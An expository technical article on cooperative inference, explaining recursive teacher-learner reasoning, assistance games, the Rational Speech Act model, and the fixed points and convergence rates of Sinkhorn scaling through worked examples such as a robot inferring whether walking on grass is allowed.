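# Cooperative inference and the fixed points of recursive teacher-learner reasoning

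## Two agents who reason about each other

Cooperative inference is a mathematical model of teaching and learning in which a teacher chooses examples to convey something she knows, and a learner interprets them knowing that someone chose them. The teacher considers what the learner will conclude from an example, while the learner considers why the teacher picked that example and not another. Cognitive scientists built the model to explain how people teach and talk. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on what people want, adopted it because a robot can learn what a person wants by watching what she does.

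*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates most of the difficulty with a small example. A robot watches a person walk to a goal, which she can reach over pavement or grass. The robot knows that walking on pavement is always allowed, but not whether walking on grass is. The person does know, and she takes the pavement. The robot must then decide what her choice implies about the grass.

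Suppose first that she only wants to reach her destination. If the grass is allowed, both routes suit her equally well and she takes the pavement half the time. If it is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. Taking the pavement is then mild evidence that the grass is forbidden. Now suppose she knows that the robot is watching and wants it to learn the rule. If the grass were allowed, she could have shown this by stepping on it. Because she didn't, the same walk is strong evidence that the grass is forbidden.

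The person in the first story is a *literal* human, who acts on the task alone, and a *literal* robot assumes it is watching such a person. In the second story she is a *pedagogic* human, who picks her route based on what a literal robot will infer from it. A robot that expects this of her is a *pragmatic* robot (Milli and Dragan mostly call this a "pedagogic robot"). The literal pair is at depth 0 and the other pair is at depth 1, and either agent could in principle go deeper.

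### The shared matrix

We can work out how strong these inferences are by putting the example in a table. The rows are the data the robot might see, and the columns are the hypotheses it is choosing between.

| M | Grass allowed | Grass forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on pavement | 1/2 | 1 |
| Walks on grass | 1/2 | 0 |

This is the shared matrix, M. Each entry measures how well a datum fits a hypothesis before either agent has reasoned about the other. Here the entries are how often a person who isn't thinking about the robot would take each route. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) sets out the general theory, in which M can be any table of non-negative numbers, not just probabilities, because the first step of reasoning rescales it.

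The literal teacher divides each entry in the table by its column's sum, then draws a datum using the probabilities in the column for the true hypothesis. The columns above already sum to 1, so her table, T, is the same as M. The literal learner divides each entry by its row's sum instead, which gives the table L. After a walk on the pavement, the robot divides 1/2 and 1 by their sum of 3/2, and gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3 and "forbidden" a probability of 2/3. After a walk on the grass, it gives "allowed" a probability of 1.

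The choice of M can change the literal learner without changing the literal teacher. Suppose the designer had put a 1 wherever the rules permit a route and a 0 elsewhere, so that the pavement row read 1 and 1. The literal teacher would behave exactly as before, since dividing by the column sums gives the same T. But the literal learner would now stay at even odds after seeing the pavement walk.

Both agents may also have priors, which are leanings from before the exchange. The learner has a prior over hypotheses, and the teacher has one over data (she might dislike wet shoes, for example). A robot that starts at two-to-one odds that the grass is allowed ends at even odds after watching the pavement walk, because the evidence cancels the prior. M and the two priors make up the common ground, which the theory assumes both agents know. Priors below are uniform unless stated otherwise.

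A person who thinks one step ahead considers what the literal robot will infer from her route. If the grass is allowed, walking on it makes the robot certain of that, while walking on the pavement leaves its belief at 1/3. A person who chooses routes in proportion to these beliefs walks on the grass three times in four. In Milli and Dragan's own picture of the example, she walks on it every time, as she would if she always took the best option. A pavement walk lowers the pragmatic robot's belief in "allowed" to 1/5 if it expects the first kind of person, and to zero if it expects the second.

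### Scoring a teacher and a learner

Whether any of this helps is a question about the pair, not about either agent alone. Yang and colleagues measure it with the Transmission Index:

TI(L, T) = (1 / number of hypotheses) × Σ L(h | d) · T(d | h)

where the sum runs over every datum d and every hypothesis h. In words: pick a hypothesis at random, let the teacher draw a datum for it, and let the learner guess a hypothesis from its beliefs. The index is the probability that the guess is right.

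Yang and colleagues illustrate it by pairing a perfectly clear teacher with three different learners. The teacher has two hypotheses and two data, and always uses the first datum to teach the first hypothesis and the second datum to teach the second.

| Learner's table L (rows are data) | How the learner reads the data | Transmission Index |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | As the teacher means them | 1 |
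| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | The wrong way round, with full confidence | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2) | As no evidence either way | 1/2 |

The teacher is the same in every row, so her clarity doesn't guarantee a high score. The learner with the worst score is no less certain than the one with the best. If that learner is paired with a teacher who swaps the data in the same way, the index returns to 1, because it measures only whether the two tables agree. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect score requires the learner to be certain of the right hypothesis after every datum the teacher might use for it, which requires at least as many data as hypotheses.

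The literal pair in the grass example scores 2/3. If the grass is allowed, the person walks on it half the time, and the robot is then always right. The other half of the time she takes the pavement and the robot is right with probability 1/3, so the average is 2/3. If the grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement and the robot is right with probability 2/3. If she always walked on the grass when it was allowed, and the robot expected this, the pair would score 1.

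The index does not measure how serious a mistake's consequences are. A robot that tramples a forbidden lawn scores the same as one that needlessly walks around a permitted lawn. To include these consequences, the theory has to model the interaction as a game.

### Why learning from a person who is watched is a teaching problem

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff. No player can gain at another's expense, so none has a reason to deceive or hold back, and the players can only go wrong by failing to coordinate or not knowing enough. For a human and a robot, the payoff is a single number that depends on the human's policy (her rule for choosing actions) and the robot's. It might be the accuracy of what the robot infers or the value of what it then does.

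An assistance game is a common-payoff game between a human and a robot in which only the human knows what earns the payoff. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it, and many papers call the game by that title, or CIRL for short. The definition specifies a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward function with a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. It also includes a prior over starting states and values of θ, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At the start, a state and a θ are drawn from the prior. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior. In each round, both players act, see each other's action and collect the same reward, and the world moves to its next state.

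The human teaches because the robot's ignorance reduces her reward, not because the definition requires it. In this respect, assistance games differ from the older method of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from someone's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is the best possible for that reward. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as she can may satisfy this assumption, but she gives a poor lesson in making coffee because she never shows where the spare supplies are.

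Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point precise with a game in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes two items of any kind, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Acting as if she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes she acts this way would see two staples, conclude that she prefers them, and make 90, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. She would therefore lose 0.02 on her own items but gain 4.1 on the robot's.

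The same calculation holds for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. In that range she does better to make one of each, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. The robot's assumption that she acts like a lone expert therefore gives her a reason to act differently. This does no harm in this game, because a robot that understands her strategy still makes the same things in response, and neither player has any reason to change again.

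Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns where the rewards lie on a grid by watching a demonstration. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned about that spot and little else. The teaching demonstration visited each of the good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better with teaching on every measure they used. The humans in these simulations were algorithms, so the result shows that teaching helps the robot learn, but not that people teach this way. The same caution applies to the larger assistance games that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the human's behaviour is also computed. She again teaches, and the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching.

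Cooperative inference is a special case of this setup. Milli and Dragan describe a two-phase game in which the human gives demonstrations and the robot then responds. If the robot acts in the world and the payoff is the reward it collects, this is an ordinary assistance game. If the robot only reports its estimate of the reward function and the payoff is the estimate's accuracy, the game is cooperative inference, with demonstrations as data and reward functions as hypotheses.

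The optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and robot could do if they agreed on their policies before she learned θ. But a designer cannot install a policy in a real person, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave open how two separate agents would arrive at policies that suit each other. Recursive reasoning is one possible answer.

### Where the models came from

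This idea predates its mathematical treatment. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners assume speakers are cooperative and use that assumption to work out what speakers mean beyond the literal content of their words. Someone who hears that some of the students passed will usually infer that some failed, since a helpful speaker who knew that all had passed would have said "all". The pragmatic robot reasons the same way about the grass the person did not walk on.

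Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into a Bayesian model of teaching in a 2008 conference paper. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) developed it in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, where the teacher favours data that raise the learner's belief in the truth and the learner interprets the data as coming from such a teacher. The teacher and learner are each defined in terms of the other, so a solution is a pair of behaviours that satisfies both definitions.

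In a test of the model, 73 undergraduates played a game in which a teacher marks points on a board to convey the position of a hidden rectangle. Any point inside the rectangle gives true information about it, but points in opposite corners show its position far more precisely. Students acting as teachers put most of their inside points in the corners (87%, after adjusting for area). Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, while students with no teacher did not. These last two groups are not fully comparable, because the students with no teacher chose which points to ask about and so saw different evidence.

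Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, did the same for single words, in what is now called the Rational Speech Act model. For example, a speaker might say "blue" to pick out one object from a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A literal listener splits its belief evenly between the two blue objects. The model's speaker prefers words that fit fewer objects. To refer to the circle, she could say "circle", which fits only one object, so she would say "blue" just a third of the time. Both words for the blue square fit two objects, so she would say "blue" half the time. A listener who works this out favours the blue square over the circle by three to two.

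Frank and Goodman asked several hundred people online to bet on words or on objects. They separately measured which objects people found salient and used this as the prior. The listeners' bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.99. Easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100, accounted for some of this, but the correlation was still 0.87 without them.

The two models differ in how far the recursive reasoning goes. Frank and Goodman's listener thinks about a speaker who thinks about a literal listener, and the reasoning stops there. Shafto and colleagues solve for the point at which neither agent would revise any further, and they add that people might reach that point without mentally working through the steps. Both models fit their own data well, so these experiments do not settle how far people actually carry the reasoning.

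In the office-supplies game, the reasoning stopped changing after one adjustment. But in the grass example, with a person who chooses in proportion, the robot's belief in "allowed" after a pavement walk fell from 1/3 to 1/5, and another round of reasoning would lower it again. Does this process always converge? If it does, what determines the point it converges to, and would people, who have limited patience for thinking about what others think, reach the same point?

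## The equations of cooperative inference and their solutions

In the grass example, each round of reasoning produced a new table for one agent by rescaling the other's. To find out where this ends, it helps to write down what must be true of two tables when neither agent has anything left to revise. Yang and colleagues define cooperative inference by two such conditions:

L(h | d) = T(d | h) · P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) · P(h′)

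T(d | h) = L(h | d) · Q(d) / Σ L(h | d′) · Q(d′)

Here P is the learner's prior over hypotheses and Q is the teacher's prior over data. The learner's equation sums over all hypotheses h′, and the teacher's equation sums over all data d′.

The learner's equation is Bayes' rule, which gives the right belief for someone who knows how the teacher picks her data. The teacher's equation has the same form, but she already knows the hypothesis, so she uses the equation to choose data, which probability theory does not require her to do. Under this rule, she uses each datum in proportion to how strongly it would lead the learner to the truth, weighted by any preference for that datum.

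Each table appears in the other's equation, so we can't solve one equation first and then the other. Instead, we usually start with a guess and iterate. We substitute M for T in the learner's equation to compute L, substitute that L into the teacher's equation to compute T, and repeat. With uniform priors, this amounts to dividing each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, repeatedly, which is called Sinkhorn scaling. A pair of tables that the procedure leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and it solves both equations.

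### Three rounds by hand

Yang and colleagues work through the smallest interesting case, which is the grass example with a 1 wherever the rules permit a route.

| M | h1: grass forbidden | h2: grass allowed |
|---|---|---|
| d1: walks on pavement | 1 | 1 |
| d2: walks on grass | 0 | 1 |

The learner goes first and divides each row by its sum. The pavement row, which sums to 2, becomes 1/2 and 1/2, and the grass row stays at 0 and 1. The teacher then divides each column of this table by its sum. The "forbidden" column changes from 1/2 and 0 to 1 and 0, and the "allowed" column changes from 1/2 and 1 to 1/3 and 2/3. So if the grass is allowed, the teacher now walks on it two times in three.

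After this, only the top right entry matters, since it determines the rest of its row or column. This entry is the probability of an error. The learner's error is believing that the grass is allowed after seeing the teacher take the pavement, and the teacher's is taking the pavement when the grass is allowed.

| Round | Learner's error | Teacher's error | Transmission Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
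| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 6/7 |
| k | 1/(2k) | 1/(2k + 1) | 2k/(2k + 1) |

The pattern is easy to prove. Whoever revises next divides the error x by the sum of x and the 1 next to it, which gives x/(1 + x). The reciprocal of that is 1/x + 1, so the reciprocal increases by 1 with each revision, from 2 to 3, 4, 5 and so on. The error therefore shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and halving it requires about doubling the total number of rounds. In the earlier version of this example, the robot's belief in "allowed" fell from 1/3 to 1/5, and both values belong to this sequence of errors. That version started from the literal human's route frequencies, which are this M with its columns already rescaled.

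Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019) explain in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* that a teacher who meant h2 would have used d2, so d1 must mean h1. In M, d1 fits both hypotheses equally well. It comes to mean h1 because h2 has a better datum available and h1 doesn't.

### The equations have many solutions

In the limit of this example, each agent pairs d1 with h1 and d2 with h2, and the index is 1. But the equations have many other solutions, so this example does not show that they lead cooperative agents to a good code in general.

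Suppose priors are uniform and there are as many data as hypotheses. Then every *doubly stochastic* matrix, a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column sums to 1, is a solution. Dividing each row or each column by its sum leaves the table unchanged, so both equations hold when both agents use it. With two data and two hypotheses, these matrices have rows (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p) for any p from 0 to 1, and the Transmission Index is p² + (1 − p)².

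Every value of p from 0 to 1 satisfies the equations. At p = 1 the agents use the code from the grass example. At p = 0 they use the opposite code, in which a walk on the grass means that the grass is forbidden, and they understand each other just as well. At p = 1/2 the teacher picks at random, the learner ignores her, and the index is 1/2.

With n hypotheses, there are n! ways to assign each one its own datum, and every such code is a solution with a perfect score. Three hypotheses have six codes, and ten have 3,628,800. Any weighted average of codes is also a solution. These averages are exactly the doubly stochastic matrices, by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann that Yang and colleagues use in their proofs.

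The analysis by Wang, Paranamana and Shafto implies that a square table can also settle into a solution with blocks of different shapes. Suppose the teacher uses d1 for both h1 and h2, and splits h3 evenly between d2 and d3. The learner then gives h1 and h2 equal probability after d1, and is certain of h3 after d2 or d3. Both agents' equations are satisfied, so neither changes, and the index stays at 2/3 even though one of the two data used for h3 could have separated h1 from h2.

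The equations have more than one solution, and the starting matrix M determines which one the agents reach. In the grass example, the zero in M ruled out the opposite code, because rescaling leaves a zero unchanged. If we move that zero to the bottom right corner, the same procedure ends at the opposite code. If we start with a 1 in every cell, it ends immediately with a learner who ignores the teacher. Yang and colleagues call M the agents' "common convention", and they describe cooperative inference as turning one convention into a more effective one without any prior agreement on a code. However, the agents still need to agree on M.

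Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe the selected solution more exactly in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, treating M as a joint distribution over data and hypotheses. When the scaling has a limit, that limit is the closest to M of all the joint distributions whose row totals match the prior over data and whose column totals match the prior over hypotheses. Closeness here is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

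This description also covers unequal priors, which can have a surprisingly strong effect. Suppose the person in the grass example dislikes wet shoes, and her prior over data is 0.8 for the pavement and 0.2 for the grass. The row totals now have to be 0.8 and 0.2, so she must take the pavement 80% of the time across both hypotheses. After scaling, she walks on the grass only 40% of the time when it is allowed, and the robot still gives "allowed" a probability of 3/8 after seeing her take the pavement. The index is 5/8 however many rounds they go through, whereas with uniform priors it approached 1.

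### A fixed point is not a Nash equilibrium

Most fixed points of the cooperative inference equations are not Nash equilibria if the agents care about correct guesses. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

Take the solution with p = 0.75, and suppose both agents earn a point whenever the learner guesses right. To convey h1, the teacher can send d1, after which the learner answers correctly with probability 0.75, or d2, after which it does so with probability 0.25. At the fixed point she sends d1 three times in four, which earns 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 points on average. She could earn 0.75 by always sending d1. She should stop sampling. So should the learner, for the same reason, and if both do, they score 1. Of all the two-by-two solutions, only the two perfect codes and the one where p = 1/2 are Nash equilibria of this game. (The last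 one survives because neither agent can gain anything while the other is acting at random.)

Shafto and colleagues' teacher aims to maximise the learner's belief in the truth. Taken literally, this also means always sending the best datum rather than sampling in proportion. The difference matters in another of Yang and colleagues' examples, where the teacher wants to convey a threshold of 1, 2 or 3. She has three data sets, one consistent only with 1, another with 1 or 2, and the last with all three. If she always picks the best data set for a literal learner, the learner is right with probability 1, 1/2 or 1/3 for thresholds 1, 2 and 3 respectively, for an average score of 0.611. But she uses a different data set for each threshold, so a learner who works this out is right every time. With best responses, the teacher and learner therefore reach a perfect code after each revises once, whereas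 sampling in proportion reaches the same code only in the limit.

### The game that the fixed point does solve

There is a game in which sampling is the right thing to do. We have to change what each agent earns.

Suppose the learner's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true hypothesis, rather than one point for a correct guess. The score is 0 if the learner was certain of the truth, and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. To maximise its average score, the learner should report exactly its Bayesian belief, because what it would lose by exaggerating when wrong outweighs, on average, what it would gain when right. Under this score, the learner's equation is its best response to the teacher.

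The teacher receives the same payoff plus a bonus equal to the entropy of her choice, a measure of how random it is. In the solution with p = 0.75, if she always sends d1 to convey h1, her payoff is log 0.75, or about −0.29, with no bonus. If she sends d1 three times in four, her average log score drops to −0.56, but the bonus is +0.56, for a total of 0. No other mixture gives a higher total, so her best response is to sample in proportion to the learner's belief, as the teacher's equation requires.

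Adding the bonus to the learner's payoff as well would not change its behaviour, because the learner can't affect how random the teacher is. We can therefore treat this as a common-payoff game whose Nash equilibria are the fixed points. A perfect code earns a log score of 0 and no bonus, for a total of 0. If the teacher instead picks between two data at random and the learner ignores her choice, the bonus is log 2 and the log score is −log 2, so the total is again 0. Every doubly stochastic solution has the same total. Perfect communication therefore has no higher payoff than noise in this game, whereas a human and robot in an assistance game would prefer perfect communication.

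### What the recursion maximises

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved a general version of this for the Rational Speech Act model, where a speaker plays the teacher and a listener plays the learner. Their objective is

G = (entropy of the teacher's choices) + α × (expected utility)

where the utility of a datum is the log of the learner's belief in the truth, minus any cost of producing the datum. The number α sets how much utility counts against randomness. At α = 1, with each datum's cost set to minus the log of its prior, the model's equations are the cooperative inference equations.

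Zaslavsky and colleagues consider every possible teacher and learner, without assuming that they follow those equations. When one agent is held fixed, the version of the other that maximises G is the one given by the model's own update. Each round of recursion is thus two steps of *alternating maximisation*, in which the teacher raises G as far as she can and then the learner does the same. G never decreases, and because it has an upper bound, its value must converge. It may not converge to its highest possible value, since improving one agent at a time can leave the pair at a point where only changing both together would raise G.

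Zaslavsky and colleagues cite *Understanding the Rational Speech Act model* (Yuan, Monroe and colleagues, 2018), among others, for the stronger conjecture that recursion always increases expected utility, which was based on simulations. The proof shows why this can fail. The entropy term depends only on the teacher, so when the learner revises, any gain in G must be a gain in utility. When the teacher revises, she may reduce utility to increase entropy.

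To see this in a small example, let both agents start from a table with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and suppose data have no cost. Set α to 1/2, so that the teacher takes the square root of each belief before rescaling.

| Step | Teacher's chance of sending the better datum | Learner's belief in the truth after it | Expected utility | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher revises | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.655 | 0.235 |
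| Learner revises | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.562 | 0.281 |
| Teacher revises | 0.63 | 0.75 | −0.690 | 0.312 |
| Learner revises | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.657 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.347 |

G rises at every step, as the theorem guarantees. Utility rises when the learner revises, falls by more when the teacher revises, and ends at the value for pure guessing. Unlimited mutual reasoning lowers the Transmission Index from 0.82 for the literal pair to 0.5. With α = 2, the odds of 9 to 1 would instead grow to 81 to 1 and beyond. With α = 1, nothing would change, because the table is already doubly stochastic.

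Zaslavsky and colleagues show that α = 1 is the dividing line more generally, provided that there are as many data as hypotheses, costs and priors are uniform, and M contains no zeros. G is highest when the teacher conveys nothing if α is below 1, and at a one-to-one code if α is above 1. Researchers had often treated a higher α as a substitute for deeper recursion, but on this analysis α determines the objective that the recursion optimizes. Expected utility can fall with depth even when α is only slightly below 1, as it did at an α of about 0.955 in a simulation in *Emergence of Pragmatic Reasoning from Least-Effort Optimization*, a two-page paper by the same researchers.

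Zeros in M limit the damage. In the grass example with α = 1/2, the recursion settles where the robot gives "allowed" a probability of 1/4 after a pavement walk, and the person takes the pavement a third of the time when the grass is allowed. The index rises to 3/4. Communication can't become completely uninformative because the person never walks on forbidden grass, so the robot can always infer from a walk on the grass that it is allowed. Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that this is roughly why earlier simulations missed the problem. Those simulations tended to start from speakers who were already about as random as the literal meanings of the words allowed, and utility cannot fall when the recursion starts from the most random such speaker.

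It is less clear whether the entropy bonus describes anything real. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret it as saved effort, because choosing words precisely is harder than choosing them at random. They also consider it a flaw, because it rewards variety even when variety serves no purpose. They simulated a speaker who has to pick out one of three faces by mentioning a hat, glasses or a mustache, and gave the speaker an extra word, such as "friend", that fits all three. With α at 0.5, the speaker used all four words almost equally often. When they changed the model to measure effort by how much information the speaker's words carry, the speaker said "friend" every time, which seems a more natural way to save effort. In an experiment with only the three original words, both models fit people's choices about equally well, with correlations of 0.98 for the original and 0.97 for the new version,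 so those data do not show which kind of effort people are saving.

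## Whether the reasoning converges, and how fast

Each round of reasoning raises the objective G or leaves it unchanged, but this doesn't prove that the agents' tables converge. When the agents sample in proportion, every doubly stochastic table has the same value of G, so G could level off while the agents kept moving from one such table to another. To prove that the tables converge, we need to track a different quantity.

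### The product along a diagonal

Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp proved a theorem in 1967 about square tables with at least one *positive diagonal*, meaning a choice of one non-zero entry in each row and each column. A positive diagonal is a possible code because it pairs each hypothesis with a different datum that fits it. If M has a positive diagonal and priors are uniform, the teacher's and learner's tables converge to the same doubly stochastic matrix.

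Yang and colleagues prove this by tracking the product of the entries on a positive diagonal from one revision to the next. Suppose there are n data and n hypotheses, and the learner has just revised. Every row sums to 1, so the table sums to n and the n column sums average 1. The teacher now divides each column by its sum. Since the diagonal has exactly one entry in each column, this divides its product by the product of the column sums. Positive numbers that average 1 have a product of at most 1, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The diagonal's product therefore rises, or stays the same if every column sum was already 1. The same argument works for the learner's revisions, with rows and columns swapped.

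The product never falls, and it can't exceed 1 because the entries are probabilities, so it must converge. Its convergence forces the row and column sums towards 1. In the grass example, the only positive diagonal matches the pavement with "forbidden" and the grass with "allowed". Its product is 1/2 after the learner's first revision, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on.

So far, this shows only that the tables get ever closer to being doubly stochastic, not that they approach a single matrix. Rescaling a row or a column multiplies the product along every diagonal by the same number. If the tables kept returning to two different limits, those limits would therefore have the same product along each diagonal. Pei Wang and colleagues cite a second theorem of Sinkhorn and Knopp, which implies that two different doubly stochastic matrices can't agree in this way, so there is only one limit.

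The product also determines which entries stay positive in the limit. Entries on the diagonal are at most 1, so none of them can fall below the product's first value, which is 1/2 in the grass example. An entry that is on no positive diagonal must go to 0, because every non-zero entry of a doubly stochastic matrix is on a positive diagonal. The entry for taking the pavement when the grass is allowed goes to 0 for this reason.

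The proof doesn't depend on how people behave. The reasoning converges just as reliably if the shared table has the rule backwards. A person whose habits differ from the table may mean something else by her walk.

### When there are more hypotheses than data

Many tables have no positive diagonal, because they aren't square or because several hypotheses fit only the same datum. Pei Wang and colleagues prove that, with uniform priors, the reasoning still converges for tables of any shape, as long as no row or column is entirely zero. A row of zeros would be a datum that fits no hypothesis, and the learner would have to divide by zero. Without a positive diagonal, though, the teacher and learner may end up with different tables.

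Suppose a speaker has two words for three objects. The first word fits only the first object, and the second fits the other two.

| M | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Word 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The listener is certain of the object after the first word, and gives each of the other two objects a probability of 1/2 after the second. The speaker has only one usable word for each object, so she uses it every time. Dividing the columns of the listener's table by their sums gives the speaker's table, and dividing the rows of the speaker's table by their sums gives the listener's. Two tables related in this way are a *stable pair*. The agents reach one immediately, and their Transmission Index is 2/3.

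However, no joint distribution over words and objects has both of the uniform totals that the priors suggest. If each object comes up a third of the time, the speaker uses the second word two times in three. If she used each word half the time, the first object would have to come up half the time. Written as joint distributions, the two possibilities are:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
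| Word 1, with equal object totals | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Word 2, with equal object totals | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Word 1, with equal word totals | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Word 2, with equal word totals | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When the joint distribution is repeatedly rescaled to fit one prior and then the other, it alternates between these two versions forever. Both versions imply the same choice of word for each object and the same belief after each word, so the agents' behaviour settles even though the joint distribution does not. The earlier description of the solution as the joint distribution closest to M with the right totals therefore applies only when such a distribution exists.

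Every stable pair splits into blocks after we reorder the rows and columns, and the teacher never uses the data in one block for the hypotheses in another. In a block with u data and v hypotheses, every column of the learner's table sums to u/v. The table above has one block with a column sum of 1 and another with column sums of 1/2.

A stable pair always exists. Every datum fits some hypothesis and every hypothesis fits some datum, so we can always divide a table into groups in which either one datum covers several hypotheses or several data cover one hypothesis. Any such division gives a stable pair. To show that the reasoning converges, Pei Wang and colleagues replace the product along a diagonal with a weighted product of all the row and column rescalings so far. Like the diagonal product, this product never decreases.

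The theorem doesn't cover unequal priors. With unequal priors, the limit has to be a joint distribution whose row totals match the teacher's prior and whose column totals match the learner's, and such a distribution may not exist.

Guillaume Wang (2026), in *Almost-sharp O(k^{-1} log k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm*, sets out when both sets of totals can hold. If M has no zeros, they always can. If M has zeros, this depends on the priors and on where the zeros are, but not on the sizes of the other entries. In the grass example, the person never walks on forbidden grass, so if her prior for walking on grass is larger than the robot's prior that the grass is allowed, no joint distribution fits both priors, as in the example with two words.

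### Why tables without zeros converge quickly

Suppose people sometimes break the rule and walk on forbidden grass one time in ten.

| M | Grass forbidden | Grass allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on pavement | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Walks on grass | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At every step of the reasoning, the agents' tables are M with each row and each column multiplied by some factor. The learner's revision replaces the row factors, and the teacher's replaces the column factors. We can therefore measure progress by comparing the current factors with the ones that produce the limit.

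*Hilbert's projective metric* is a convenient way to measure the distance between two lists of positive numbers. We divide each number in the first list by its counterpart in the second, and the distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio divided by the smallest. Doubling every number in one list doesn't change the distance, which is what we want because doubling all the row factors and halving all the column factors leaves the table unchanged.

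The learner adds up each row of M, weighting each entry by the current factor for its column, and the new row factor is one divided by that sum. Taking reciprocals doesn't change the distance between two lists of factors, and neither does multiplying by fixed priors. Only the addition changes it, and it brings the lists closer together because each row's sum mixes the factors from all the columns.

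How much closer depends on the *cross ratio*. In a two-by-two table, this is the product of the entries on one diagonal divided by the product on the other. For M it is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.1) = 9. In a larger table, we take the largest cross ratio, θ, in any two rows and two columns. Each revision then multiplies the distance by at most

κ = (√θ − 1) / (√θ + 1)

according to a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff from 1957, as stated in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026). Joel Franklin and Jens Lorenz applied this to Sinkhorn scaling in 1989. With θ = 9, κ is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1/2. Each revision at least halves the distance, and a full round, with one revision by each agent, removes at least three quarters of it.

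We can check this by calculating the first few revisions. The limit has 0.75 on its main diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, because that is the only doubly stochastic matrix with a cross ratio of 9.

| Revision | Distance from the limit | Top left entry of the new table |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.511 | |
| Learner, round 1 | 0.251 | 0.643 |
| Teacher, round 1 | 0.125 | 0.794 |
| Learner, round 2 | 0.063 | 0.726 |
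| Teacher, round 2 | 0.031 | 0.762 |

When the robot has just revised, the top left entry is its belief that the grass is forbidden after it sees the person take the pavement. When the person has just revised, the same entry is the probability that she takes the pavement if the grass is forbidden. Both values are within 0.025 of the limit after two rounds.

The bound from the cross ratio holds from the first revision, but it can underestimate the speed of convergence for larger tables. Philip Knight found the exact long-run rate in 2008 (explained in He, 2026, *Global Sinkhorn Convergence and Spectral Stability of Matrix Scaling*). The rate is the square of the limiting table's second singular value, which measures how strongly the data and hypotheses are linked. The singular value is 0 if the data carry no information about the hypotheses, and 1 if the table splits into separate blocks.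 Here it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so a quarter of the distance remains after each full round, which agrees with the cross-ratio bound.

Agents can converge quickly without communicating well. In this example, the literal pair has a Transmission Index of 0.595, and unlimited reasoning raises it only to 0.625. If people break the rule less often, the index at the limit is higher, but the agents take longer to converge.

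| How often people walk on forbidden grass | Distance left after a full round | Rounds to cut the distance a thousandfold | Index at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 25% | 5 | 0.625 |
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 18 | 0.834 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% | 55 | 0.941 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 173 | 0.980 |

A clear code requires a large cross ratio, and a large cross ratio weakens the contraction towards the limit. If nobody ever walks on forbidden grass, the cross ratio is infinite, κ is 1, and the argument no longer guarantees that each step moves closer to the limit.

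The argument also requires agents to sample proportionally (α = 1), because the cross ratio changes every round for any other α. These theorems therefore don't establish where greedier agents end up.

### Why vanishing entries slow it down

In the original grass example, by contrast, which has a zero, the learner's error after k rounds is 1/(2k), so cutting it from 1/2 to 1/2,000 takes a thousand rounds.

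Convergence is slow because the error has to disappear completely, but each revision removes only a fraction x/(1 + x) of an error x. This fraction shrinks with the error, from a third when x is 0.5 to about 1% when x is 0.01. No positive, finite factor can turn a positive entry into zero, so the row and column factors must keep growing or shrinking forever.

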